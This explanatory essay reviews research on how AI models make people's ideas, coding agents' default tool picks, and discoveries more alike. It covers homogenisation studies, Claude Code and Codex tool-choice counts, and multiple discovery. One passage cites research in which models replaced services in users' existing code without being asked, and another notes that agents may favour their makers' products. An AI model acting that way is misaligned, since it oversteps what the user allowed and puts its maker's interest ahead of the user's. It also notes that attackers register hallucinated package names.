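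Of the 36 participants, 23 wrote down ideas of their own before asking ChatGPT anything, and only one copied its whole output unedited. But 31 pasted the task into ChatGPT word for word, so most began with the same question. Those who started with their own ideas did not end up with more unusual ones than the others, although an experiment this small could easily have missed a modest benefit. People who entered more prompts did score higher for unusual ideas, perhaps because follow-up questions help or because people with unusual ideas ask more of them.

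Suggestions may also influence people who reject them. Someone who turns down five app ideas, for example, may still go on thinking about apps. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, draw on older research in which cues from people's surroundings influenced which ideas came to mind. A model now gives similar cues to millions of people.

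*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of people creating things with AI and found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports the effect as d = 0.334. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random piece made with AI will be more typical than a random piece made without it about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Even a small average effect could produce many more matches among millions of users, but an average similarity score can't show how many.

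The effect was stronger when the task limited what people could write about than when they had almost free choice, so a question about one particular adapter may lead people to more similar ideas than a question about what to do at the weekend. The researchers also told PsyPost of preliminary evidence that the similarity persists after people stop using the AI. If that holds up, a model could influence even the ideas people have away from the computer.

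*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite effect in an experiment with more than 800 people from over 40 countries. Participants saw example ideas before writing one of their own. Some saw only ideas from earlier participants, while others saw a few or many from ChatGPT. With many ChatGPT examples, the group's ideas became more diverse, but individual ideas were no more creative.

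The comparison may explain the result. People who saw no AI ideas were looking at each other's, so their ideas could converge, and the ChatGPT examples may have interrupted that. Participants also didn't ask a model for an answer they could use. People who don't share a model often still share a feed, and a person in a fashionable field may get much the same ideas from either.

### Suggesting an idea or helping with one

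Once someone has picked an option, a model can make it easy to try, as the models did for Ronacher. But a model can also make it easy to try a person's own odd idea, so this help doesn't necessarily make projects more alike.

Dong and Yakura (2026) separated these two kinds of help in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*. In March 2026 they asked 644 people to write metaphors for four experiences, such as sitting through a boring class or living in a very messy room. One group worked alone. Another received five metaphors from GPT-4o before writing and could use, change or ignore them. People in the third group wrote their own metaphor first, then received five explanations from GPT-4o of why it fitted.

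To measure variety, the researchers calculated how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same subject.

| Writers | Alone | GPT-4o suggested metaphors | GPT-4o only suggested explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Other native languages | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

(Higher numbers mean that the metaphors were more alike.)

The metaphors became more alike when GPT-4o suggested them, but not measurably when it only helped explain them. Without AI, non-native English speakers produced a more varied set of metaphors than native speakers did. This difference was no longer detectable when GPT-4o supplied the ideas.

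When the researchers included the explanations in the comparison, the texts in both AI groups were more alike than those of people working alone. Help with the explanations made the wording more uniform but left the ideas as varied as before. This suggests deciding what to make before opening the chat, although writing down a few ideas first was not enough in the smaller ChatGPT experiment.

People still have a reason to accept the model's ideas. A separate panel of 351 people rated the metaphors without knowing how the writers had produced them. Suggested metaphors raised the scores for aptness and explanation by 3 to 4 points out of 100, but they helped the most original metaphors much less than the least original ones.

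Writing a metaphor takes a minute or two, while a software project can take weeks. The extra time gives a user's knowledge and taste more chance to change the idea, but it also makes projects that a model can build unaided more attractive. If coding agents handle familiar projects better than strange ones, the ease of building with them will favour familiar projects. None of these experiments measured this effect.

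Dong and Yakura also tried to replace the writers with models. For each person they built a persona from facts such as age, education, income and political views, then had three families of models write as these personas. Every set the models wrote was less varied than any of the human sets. The most varied, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, had 75% of the diversity of what people wrote alone.

This seems to contradict the fitness experiment, where random personas matched people. The measures differ, since Dong and Yakura used embeddings, which can make models' ideas look more uniform than they are. The personas differ too. Telling a model that someone is 36 and has a degree may do little to change its ideas, while mentioning a past campaign for library funding may lead it to a more unusual one. If so, users would get more variety by mentioning what they know and care about than by filling in a profile,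 but nobody has tested the two kinds of detail side by side.

### Using several providers

Dong and Yakura conclude that spreading people across different companies' models would not restore the lost variety. Their experiment with people can't show this, because everyone who had AI help used GPT-4o. They rely instead on the finding of Jiang and colleagues that different models give similar answers, and on their own simulations, in which every family of models was less varied than people. But even if each model gives a narrow range of answers, that range could differ from one model to another, so using several could still add variety.

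Switching models helps if they tend to suggest different ideas. Suppose two models each give their most common suggestion to 30% of their users. If both models have the same top suggestion, two random users both get it 9% of the time, however users are split between the models. If the top suggestions differ and half of the users go to each model, the chance that two users get the same top suggestion falls to 4.5%. With users split evenly among ten models that all have different top suggestions, it would be 0.9%.

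In practice, different models' most common suggestions are often the same. Nine models proposed Glyphfall, and Wenger and Kenett found that unrelated models' answers were hardly more varied than those of Meta's Llama models. All nine models in the research-ideas study tended to propose connecting existing work. So Dong and Yakura are probably right about the most popular suggestions. Using a second provider may help with less common ones, but the experiments don't measure how much, and none of them compared people who all used one model with people spread across several.

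### Forgetting where the idea came from

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested whether people remember which ideas came from a chatbot. They asked 184 people in the US and the UK to come up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then to write a sentence about each idea. The participants used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, and worked alone on the rest.

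About a week later, they saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each one they recognised, they said whether the idea had been their own or had come with AI support. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would test their memory.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% |
| Chatbot | Person | 37.7% |
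| Person | Chatbot | 64.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% |

When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the person had written it up, people wrongly claimed the idea as their own in about 60% of cases, which is worse than guessing by coin toss. They made this mistake because they nearly always remembered having worked on the idea. Their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 for these ideas and was about the same whether they were right or wrong.

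The test's design probably contributed to this. People saw the sentence rather than the original idea, and 58% said features of the writing, such as its tone or grammar, could help them decide. Many may have recognised their own sentence and assumed the idea was theirs too. That would also explain why, when the chatbot had written the sentence, people credited it with about a third of their own ideas.

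For software, the risk therefore depends on who builds the project. If a coding agent both suggests a project and writes it, the nearest case is the last row of the table, where people were right 79% of the time. Someone who gets an idea in a chat and then builds it by hand, or describes it to friends in their own words, is closer to the second row.

Older research on unconscious plagiarism is consistent with this. *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* summarises a 2007 experiment by Stark and colleagues, in which people became more likely to claim someone else's idea as their own after improving it, but not after merely imagining it. Anyone who works on a project for weeks keeps improving it. However, people may remember how a project they care about began better than they remember one of forty exercises from an online study.

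When people forget that a model suggested their idea, a similar project by someone else looks like a coincidence, though forgetting doesn't make the two projects more alike. They also have one less reason to ask the model again and see whether other people would get the same idea. Zindulka told the University of Bayreuth that documenting from the start how people create something works better than asking them afterwards. For a project that began in a chat, the saved conversation may already be a sufficient record.

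### Choosing the task

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the task, which was either designing fitness products or writing about a messy room. Ronacher's worry is about the earlier decision of what to work on, and why he and his acquaintance both chose CarPlay.

Models could affect what people choose to build more than the experiments suggest. When people are all given the same task, their work is already similar, and a model can only narrow it further within that topic. People with a free weekend can choose from thousands of topics, and a model could lead many people to the same one.

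The effect could also be smaller, because people at home take their own circumstances into account and, unlike paid participants, can reject every suggestion and make nothing. To measure the effect, researchers would have to find people who had not yet decided what to make, give a random half of them access to a model, and record what everyone started over the following months.

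## Tools chosen by coding agents

If a developer tells a coding agent to "add a database" without naming a product, the agent picks one. It then installs the product's packages (ready-made code that other programmers have published) and connects them to the project, perhaps before the developer has thought about alternatives. People can turn down a suggested project idea without any rework, but replacing a database after an agent has built on it means rewriting part of the program.

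A few agents make most of these delegated choices. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), Claude, Codex, Cursor and Copilot account for more than 80% of coding-agent adoption, so a default in any one of them can reach many projects.

### Claude Code in February 2026

In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) measured these defaults in Anthropic's coding agent. They prepared four small starter projects: a Next.js web application, a Python web service, a React app that runs entirely in the browser, and a command-line program. Next.js and React are JavaScript toolkits for building websites. They then wrote 100 requests that named no tool, with five wordings for each of 20 kinds of tool. Some kinds made no sense for some projects, which left 270 pairings of request and project. They ran each pairing three times on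 each of three Claude models, resetting the project each time, and collected 2,430 answers.

Claude Code then read the answers and found a single main choice in 2,073 of them. In more than half of the others, the agent had asked a question or requested permission to proceed.

In some categories, one tool got almost all the picks. GitHub Actions, which can test code automatically whenever someone changes it, got 152 of the 162 picks in its category. Stripe got 64 of 70 for payments, and shadcn/ui, a set of ready-made buttons and forms, got 64 of 71. Picks in other categories were much more varied. For sending live updates to users, the most common choice was for Claude Code to write the feature itself, with only 21% of picks. Across all categories, it wrote its own code in 252 picks (12%).

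When Ong and Vikati ran a request three times with the same model and project, the model chose the same tool in all three runs 73% of the time and in two of the three 25% of the time. Two users making the same request under those conditions would therefore get the same tool about 81% of the time (0.73 + 0.25 × 1/3).

Claude Code's choices depended heavily on the project. It always chose Vercel to host the two JavaScript web projects, but 82% of its hosting picks for the Python project were Railway. For user logins, it usually chose NextAuth.js in the Next.js project and always wrote its own code in the Python one. Ong and Vikati point out that some of these results are circular, because an agent will naturally choose the FastAPI framework for a project that already uses it.

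They report that, with JavaScript and Python counted separately, all three models had the same top tool in 18 of the 20 categories. That figure overstates their agreement, since in the results for individual projects the three models shared a top pick in 38 of 54 cases, or 70%. For example, the 18 include database libraries, although in the Next.js project one model mostly chose Prisma and another chose only Drizzle.

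Popularity doesn't explain all the picks. Claude Code never picked Redux, a widely used library for keeping track of what is happening in an app, though it mentioned Redux in 23 answers and offered it as a second choice in two more. Zustand, a newer rival, got 57 of the 88 picks. Jest, a well-known testing tool, got 7 picks to Vitest's 101. The models had evidently learned about the older tools, so something other than familiarity determined their choices.

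Ong and Vikati can't tell whether Claude chooses a tool because it is better or because it appears more often in the training data. They also relied on Claude to interpret its own answers, and about 85% of the interpretations were correct in a manual check of 50. The projects cover only JavaScript and Python. Real developers also often have preferences that these requests left out.

Amplifying (2026), which published the study, also has a commercial interest in it. The company sells tool makers measurements of how often coding agents choose their products and helps them improve the results, so it benefits if they believe that agents now decide which tools succeed. That is a reason to doubt its warning that unpicked tools become invisible. There is less reason to doubt the counts, since it published the raw answers.

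### When the model changes

In July 2026, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the February requests with Fable 5, a newer Claude model. Fable chose custom code in 21.4% of its 761 picks, compared with 20.5% for Opus 4.8, another recent model, and 11% for Sonnet 4.5, the most conventional of the February models. (The February report gave 9.5% for Sonnet because it divided by all answers, including those without a clear pick.) For caching, which means keeping a copy of data so that a program needn't fetch it again, Fable chose custom code in 57% of its picks, while Sonnet had never done so.

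The most common answer changed in six of the 19 categories that Amplifying compared. The results for individual projects show more clearly what happens to someone who keeps making the same request while the model behind the agent changes:

| Request and project | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database library, Next.js | Prisma 79% | Drizzle 100% | Drizzle 93% |
| Database library, Python | SQLModel 77% | SQLModel 75% | SQLAlchemy 73% |
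| Background tasks, Python | Celery 100% | FastAPI BackgroundTasks 44% | ARQ 45% |
| Caching, Python | Redis 93% | Custom code 50% | Custom code 54% |
| Buttons and forms, React | shadcn/ui 77% | shadcn/ui 90% | Mantine 100% |

Each percentage comes from at most 15 answers, so small differences mean little, but several of these changes are nearly complete reversals. Everyone who leaves the choice open gets the new default when they switch models. If thousands of people switch in the same month without specifying a tool, many will start using Drizzle at once without having read the same post or spoken to each other. This would look like a fashion, and it could partly be one, because developers' enthusiasm may influence both their own choices and the text that companies use to train the next model.

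Differences in training other than the age of the data must also affect which tools models choose, and post-training is an obvious candidate. Ong and Vikati suggested in February that newer models choose newer tools because their training data is more recent. But the July report gives the same training cutoff, August 2025, for all three February models, including the two that disagreed completely about Prisma. Fable also moved from SQLModel to SQLAlchemy, the older library that SQLModel builds on.

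Even models with equally recent data can have different defaults. Fable and Opus 4.8 both answered 248 of the requests. They agreed 95% of the time on whether to write custom code or use an existing product, but only 80% of the time on the exact tool. For the React project's buttons and forms, Opus 4.8 still recommended shadcn/ui, while Fable had switched to Mantine.

Custom code is hard to interpret as evidence of convergence. Two projects with their own caches share no package, but their code could still be nearly identical if the same model wrote both. Amplifying didn't compare the code, but it found that all 16 of Fable's custom caches came with a note naming Redis as the eventual replacement. In another project, Fable's stated reason for writing its own login system was that Supabase needed an account and keys that only the user could create. The starter projects had no accounts and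 almost no data, which probably led to more custom code, so its share could be lower in a larger project. The increase in that share between models is more reliable because the requests and projects stayed the same.

### Agents from different companies

Switching to another company's agent can change which tools are chosen more than switching models within one company. In *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, Ong (2026) gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the same 60 requests in five projects, covering 12 categories of tool, and collected 735 answers from each. The agents had the same most common answer in 7 of the 12 categories. In six of those, the answer was custom code. In the other, it was Grafana, a product for collecting records of what a program has been doing.

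They agreed more when the project's framework had a well-known tool of its own. In a Ruby on Rails project, both usually chose Pundit to control what each user may do. In the Next.js project, both usually chose Vercel's service for scheduled tasks.

Some of the largest gaps between the agents involved products that their makers had bought. Codex chose Statsig, an OpenAI acquisition, in 20 of 75 answers about feature flags, which let developers turn a feature on for only some users. Claude Code mentioned Statsig in 28% of its answers but never chose it. Claude Code chose Bun, an Anthropic acquisition that runs JavaScript programs, in 19 of 30 answers, while Codex chose it in 4 of 30. Ong included these two categories because of the acquisitions, so they don't fairly represent how often the agents differ. The gaps also don't prove that either company steered its model, since differences in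 training data could produce them.

The preference for the maker's own products is sometimes clearer. Amplifying found that Dots, another OpenAI agent, used OpenAI's platform by default when building apps. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites earlier research in which models favoured particular cloud companies and sometimes replaced services in a user's existing code without being asked.

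How often agents choose custom code also depends on how researchers set up the test. In Ong's comparison, custom code made up 33% of picks for Claude Code and 28% for Codex. Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick for Your Stack* summarises a similar test by Armature, which also sells services to tool makers. In that test, custom code made up 19% of picks for Claude Code and 10% for Codex and Cursor.

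Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, compared Claude Sonnet 5 with models from two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai. Each model ran inside its maker's own coding agent. They asked 60 questions in both English and Chinese, ran each one twice in two to five projects, and collected 1,860 answers.

In English, any two agents had the same top pick 59% to 63% of the time, while an agent repeated its top pick on a second run 65% to 79% of the time. Switching to another company's agent therefore added some variety, but much of the disagreement would have appeared even if two people had asked the same agent. The Chinese models agreed with Claude about as often as with each other, so there was no sign that they had learned Claude's choices in particular.

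The language of the question had a larger effect. Vendors that mainly serve mainland China received less than 2% of each agent's picks when the question was in English. When it was in Chinese, their share rose to 20% for Claude, 26% for Kimi and 31% for GLM, although every request came from an American internet address. The agents often recommended one product for use in China and another for use elsewhere. Some reasons were practical, such as Google's notification service not reaching Android phones in China. Chinese vendors made up more than half of the Chinese-language picks for text messages and notifications, but none of those for search.

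People who write to an agent in different languages may therefore get different defaults, so translating a question is also a useful way to test where a choice came from. Language made no difference when a question was specific enough. Two questions asked for specialised kinds of database, and all 48 answers, in both languages, chose TiDB. Common need is a good explanation for this agreement, because few products fit such a description.

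The agents differed most when asked which language model to build an app on. Claude Code recommended Anthropic's models in all 60 answers. Kimi and GLM never recommended their own makers' models in English, but did in about half of their Chinese answers.

### Libraries and programming languages

Researchers at King's College London and elsewhere had found strong defaults before Amplifying began its studies. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, which first appeared in March 2025, Twist, Harman and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave the models 525 Python tasks and told them to use at least one library. The task descriptions didn't name the libraries used in the reference solutions.

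All eight models used the same three libraries most often: NumPy for numbers, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts. The reference solutions to 305 tasks did not use NumPy, but answers to 192 of those tasks did. A reference solution is only one way to do a task, and the instruction to use a library may have encouraged models to use NumPy, although other wordings gave similar results.

Each model used only 32 to 39 libraries, but this probably reflects the tasks more than the models, because the reference solutions used only 34 in total. Twist and colleagues took the small number as further evidence of a lack of variety.

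Their test with new projects is better evidence. They asked each of eight models 100 times to write the first code for each of five projects. For a database project, every model used SQLAlchemy in at least 99% of its answers. For a program that collects information from websites, every model used Beautiful Soup and Requests every time. The models came from six developers, so switching between those developers would rarely have changed the libraries used in these two projects.

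These models usually chose established libraries. For a web server, 88% of answers used Flask (released in 2010) and 9% used FastAPI (2018), even though FastAPI's popularity on GitHub was growing much faster. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, using FastAPI in 48% of its answers and Flask in 39%. In the later Amplifying results, the newer tools Vitest and Drizzle were ahead of Jest and Prisma, respectively, which suggests that language models' tendency to choose older tools is not permanent.

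When Twist and colleagues also left the programming language open, the models used Python for 90% to 97% of benchmark tasks. Many of these tasks were short exercises that suit Python. The researchers also described five projects that needed speed or close control of the computer, for which languages such as C++ and Rust are usually better. Python was still the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust.

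When Twist and colleagues asked the models to rank languages for each of the five projects, the top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only 7 of 40 cases. A user who asks for advice before building may therefore end up with a different language from one who just asks for the program. Amplifying used both kinds of request, such as asking which database to use and telling the agent to add logins, so its totals combine what agents recommend with what they do.

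### New projects and existing ones

An agent's defaults matter much less once a project has its own way of doing things. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested four agents from two companies on six small decisions, such as how to name the fields in a program's replies. In projects with no example to follow, the agents chose the same default in 359 of 360 runs. When all six existing parts of the project did the opposite, the agents followed the project in 359 of 360 runs.

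These were matters of style, where copying the existing code is easy. Choosing a database involves more considerations and may not produce such extreme results. Agents in a planned experiment, *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), will face a choice closer to that one. Their instructions will require them to use an existing library without specifying which, and the experiment will test whether one library gets more than half of the picks.

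Coding agents have few chances to introduce new tools in real projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that coding agents had proposed to software projects. About 30% of the changes used a library, but only 1.3% added a new one to the project. The agents used a wider range of libraries than the models in the earlier experiments.

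Coding agents may still have their defaults despite that variety. The projects already had most of their libraries, so the agents were often continuing choices that someone else had made. People who start from an empty folder, including many of the hobbyists Ronacher has in mind, are more exposed to defaults.

### Effects on what people use

Amplifying's studies measured which tools coding agents picked in experiments. A picked tool comes into use only if the developer keeps it, and Amplifying states in its reports that the picks are not adoption data. The available adoption figures don't show how much the agents have changed which tools developers use.

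*ADK Arena* (2026) found that the top five of 51 frameworks for building AI agents received more than 93% of their combined downloads. LangChain alone had 233 million a month. A strong shared default could produce this concentration, but so could ordinary popularity. Earlier research on JavaScript frameworks, cited in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, found that people adopt tools because others use them. Automated systems also add to download counts by fetching the same package repeatedly.

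Programmers are publishing new packages faster. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) estimates that the yearly growth rate of new packages on PyPI, the main Python archive, rose by about 18 log points after coding agents began to spread in early 2025. One year at the higher rate gives about 20% more new packages than the earlier trend would have (e^0.179 ≈ 1.20). However, new packages do little for the variety of finished software if nobody uses them.

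Individual developers may also be trying more libraries. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) found that GitHub users whose code contained more AI-written material were more active and experimented more with libraries. The researchers found no statistically significant link when they repeated the analysis on data up to 2021, when nearly all the code flagged as AI-written must have been flagged by mistake. This makes it less likely that their detection method created the result.

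People's work can become more alike even when each person experiments more. If an agent introduces a thousand JavaScript developers to Drizzle, each has tried something new, but they all now use the same tool. Researchers could separate these effects by tracking rival tools, such as Prisma and Drizzle, before and after the release of a new model and comparing new projects built by agents with new projects people wrote themselves, but none of these studies does so.

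### Gains and risks of a common set of tools

Shared tools have advantages. Twist and colleagues note that established libraries are often better maintained and produce more reliable code, and that common choices make programs easier to combine. A developer who joins a project built on PostgreSQL probably knows how to use it already, and can find answers online when something breaks. A sensible default also saves someone with no preference hours of comparing options. People can still make very different things with the same tools. For example, two unrelated shops can both take payments through Stripe.

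A model's default tool might also be the one it uses best. In *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) scored the quality of code that six models wrote with 170 Python libraries. They compared 188 pairs of libraries that do similar jobs. Only 11% of the comparisons showed a substantial difference, and in 86% of the pairs the better library depended on the model. Some of this variation could be noise, because many of the differences were small and another language model did much of the scoring. Still, code quality usually gives little reason for everyone to use the same library.

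The main worry is that good new tools will go unnoticed. In the tests by Twist and colleagues, pandas appeared in answers to 58% of the tasks, while no model used Polars, a newer alternative. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) argues that this preference for popular tools could reinforce itself. Popular tools appear in more public code, models learn from that code and recommend the same tools, and people who follow the recommendations then publish more code that uses them.

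This is plausible, but the Amplifying results show that the loop doesn't always keep a popular tool in the lead. Recent Claude models rarely or never chose Redux and Prisma, even though both appear in years of public code. The bigger risk to a tool maker may be a sudden change of default, for reasons nobody outside the AI company can see.

Projects that use the same package also share its flaws. Different models even invent some of the same package names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five recent models and found that between 3.6% and 5% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. All five models invented 104 of the same names. An attacker can publish harmful code under such a name and wait for people to install it on a model's advice. At least 23 of the suggested names had already belonged to harmful packages that the archives had removed.

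Those 104 names are also unusually clear evidence of shared defaults, because neither popularity nor quality can explain why five models suggest a package that doesn't exist. Some of the names may be obvious guesses, though, since programmers name packages in predictable ways.

The people who maintain shared tools may also lose income or recognition, even as downloads rise. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) argues that many open-source projects depend on direct contact with users for these, and that agents replace some of that contact. A developer whose agent installed a library may never visit its website or learn who wrote it.

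Developers can avoid an unwanted default by naming the tool they want or starting from code that already uses it. Both require knowing of an alternative, and people who leave the choice to the agent often don't know of one.

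## New capabilities that many people find at once

When a new model release makes it possible to build something people have wanted for years, several of them will probably build it within the same few weeks. This can happen even if the model doesn't suggest the project or choose any part of it.

### Multiple discovery before language models

People made the same discoveries independently long before language models existed. Sociologists call this multiple discovery. *How common is independent discovery?* gives examples including calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed, and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for patents at nearly the same time. (Roughly) Daily (2025) mentions more recent inventions, including the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle invented separately in the 1930s, and the integrated circuit, which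 Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented in 1959.

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 such cases in a paper called "Are inventions inevitable?" They argued that an invention becomes likely once the knowledge and parts it needs are available, whoever is working at the time. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert K. Merton argued that even when a discovery has one known discoverer, other researchers were often working on it too and stopped when they heard that a rival had finished.

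Forty years after Ogburn and Thomas wrote about multiple discovery, Merton (1963) complained that many people kept rediscovering the idea without taking it any further.

In Ogburn and Thomas's terms, a new language model can be the last missing part of an invention. It reaches everybody on almost the same day, unlike a new instrument or a scientific journal in the nineteenth century.

### How the number of coincidences grows

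The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton modelled multiple discovery with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of rare, independent events when their average number is known. Suppose a thousand people want to solve a problem and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of managing it. The average number of successes, written μ, is then 1. The probability of exactly k successes is

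P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

where k! means 1 × 2 × … × k, and 0! is 1.

With μ = 1, the probability that nobody succeeds is e^(−1), or 36.8%. The probability that exactly one person does is also 36.8%, which leaves 26.4% for two or more. Since nobody can list the discoveries that were never made, the useful figure is the share of multiples among those that somebody made. That is 26.4 / 63.2, or 42%. For any average, the share works out as

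share of multiples = 1 − μ / (e^μ − 1)

| Average successes (μ) | Nobody succeeds | One person succeeds | Two or more succeed | Multiples among discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 9.0% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 26.4% | 42% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 14.9% | 80.1% | 84% |

Now suppose a new model triples each person's chance to 3 in 1,000. Then μ rises to 3 and 84% of the discoveries made are multiples, even though people want the same things as before and the model has suggested nothing. Rising capability alone can therefore produce many more coincidences.

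A model release also brings successes closer together in time. If people solve a problem at an average rate of three in three years, the chance that someone else finishes within two weeks of the first success is only about 4%. Most of the others will hear the news before they finish and, as Merton observed, may stop. If a new model leads to the same three successes in six weeks instead, the average number of further successes within two weeks rises from 0.04 to 1, and the chance of at least one rises to 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. The total is the same, but it now looks like a race instead of a single discovery. Hobbyists also have less reason than scientists to stop, since somebody else's working CarPlay adapter doesn't spoil their own.

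More capable models don't necessarily make a larger share of projects match. People will concentrate on a long-wanted project if a release makes only that one feasible, but they may spread out if it makes thousands feasible, since each person has time for only a few. μ could then be small for most of the new projects. The number of matches could still grow along with the number of projects, as with new apps in the App Store.

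This kind of coincidence is also less worrying than a shared default. If five people wanted the same tool last year and can only now build it, the model let them act on a wish they already shared. Finished work may still become more uniform, because five similar tools now exist where there were none.

### Objections to counting multiples

Simonton's model fits the historical lists fairly well, but so do versions of it with different assumptions. In computer simulations, he added complications such as a limited stock of discoveries, people hearing of each other's successes and failures, and some problems being easier than others. The versions produced the same distribution of double, triple and larger multiples, but different numbers of possible discoveries that nobody made. Historians therefore can't tell from a list of multiples which of these assumptions is right.

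A more basic problem with the lists is deciding when two discoveries are the same. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented incandescent bulbs in 1880. An engineer might count these as two inventions, while a historian writing a general account would count them as one. More discoveries count as multiples when they are described more loosely. Software projects such as the Glyphfall games raise the same difficulty.

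It is also hard to establish that two people worked independently. Even if they never corresponded, they may have read the same journal or had the same teacher. The formula assumes that one person's success has no effect on another's. Any contact between them breaks that assumption, whether it encourages the second person or leads them to give up.

The critics in *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026) add that the theory doesn't account for singletons, the discoveries that only one person makes, and that it neglects the education, focus and passion of creative people. The complaint about singletons applies more to the lists, which omit them, than to Simonton's model, where they make up 58% of the discoveries made at μ = 1. But the critics are right that people are not interchangeable. A thousand people may want a proof, while only three know enough to recognise a correct one when a model writes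 it. A new model can help those three enormously and do little for the rest, so the number of people who want something done is a poor guide to μ.

### Step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3

Some of a model's abilities go unnoticed after its release until somebody works out how to elicit them. The best-documented example is step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. That July, early users, some of whom were using it through the text adventure game AI Dungeon, noticed that it failed most multiplication problems when asked only for the answer. They found they could get it to solve such problems by writing a fictional conversation in which a character worked through each one step by step.

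The trick works because the model can use what it has already written to predict each new token. To answer 37 × 24 directly, it has to get the first digit right before writing any intermediate steps. If it first writes that 37 × 20 is 740 and 37 × 4 is 148, it only has to add those two numbers to get 888.

*You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, records one such attempt from July 2020. In the comments, the person who devised the prompts wrote that finding the right ones "was not trivial" and that they had almost quit several times. Evidently, not everyone found this ability as soon as they got access.

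The technique became widely known in 2022, after a Google paper that January called it chain-of-thought prompting. The researchers gave models a few worked examples that included the reasoning as well as the answers. A second paper, in May, showed that the examples were not essential. Its abstract, quoted in *Impact of let's think step by step is all you need*, reports that adding "Let's think step by step" before each answer made models decent reasoners. On one set of arithmetic word problems, this raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7%.

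*Chain-of-thought reasoning* points out that the GPT-3 paper came out 19 months before the first of these papers, and concludes that a public model was much more capable than people had thought. That is broadly right but oversimplifies the delay, because some users had known since July 2020. The 2022 result with "Let's think step by step" also came from a later version of GPT-3 with more training, so it doesn't show that the original could have done equally well.

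Users had the technique about a year and a half before the paper that named it, but it is much less clear how many people found it independently. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, and several academic teams described it again after 2020. By then the early users had been sharing their prompts on blogs and social media, where anyone interested in GPT-3 could see them. People also disagree about whether the academic work owed anything to AI Dungeon. One view is that the technique spread in 2022 because models had become good enough to benefit from it, which would explain the researchers' timing without any influence from the game. Several people could also easily have thought of trying it on a model, because teachers have long told children to show their working.

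Individual users discovered other abilities of GPT-3. *GPT-3* credits Sharif Shameem with discovering that it could write JSX, a kind of code for web pages, from a plain description of some buttons. Harley Turan found that it could match emoji with plausible colour codes. These users had the same model in the same period but found different abilities, so shared access alone does not lead everyone to the same discovery.

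When an ability takes luck or persistence to find, the first people to find it are scattered over months, and many people find it at once only after somebody publishes a good prompt. They may all feel that they have just discovered what their model can do, although a post or a paper led them to it rather than the model's release.

### Two RSA records in 16 days

In September 2026 two engineers at different companies, using different coding agents, broke the same record for factoring RSA numbers, one after the other. Each RSA number is the product of two large secret primes. RSA is a widely used encryption scheme, and anyone who can recover the primes behind a key can read the messages it protects. The company RSA Security published a list of these numbers in 1991 as a challenge. The largest that anyone had publicly factored before was RSA-250, which has 829 bits and was factored in February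 2020.

On 3 September Eric Lu, an engineer at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, announced that he had factored the 862-bit number RSA-260. Cook (2026) reported the announcement the same day in *New RSA number factored*. On 19 September Stephen Weis (2026), who works at Anthropic, published the factors of an 896-bit number in *RSA-896*. He had found them with Anthropic's Claude. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, described both factorizations as records.

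Both men used an established method called the general number field sieve. It searches for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the target number. To factor 91, for instance, start with 10², which is 100 and leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 91. Since 9 is 3², 91 equals 10² − 3², which is (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), or 7 × 13. For a number with 260 digits, the software must collect billions of partial results, a stage called sieving, and then solve a huge system of equations to combine them into squares.

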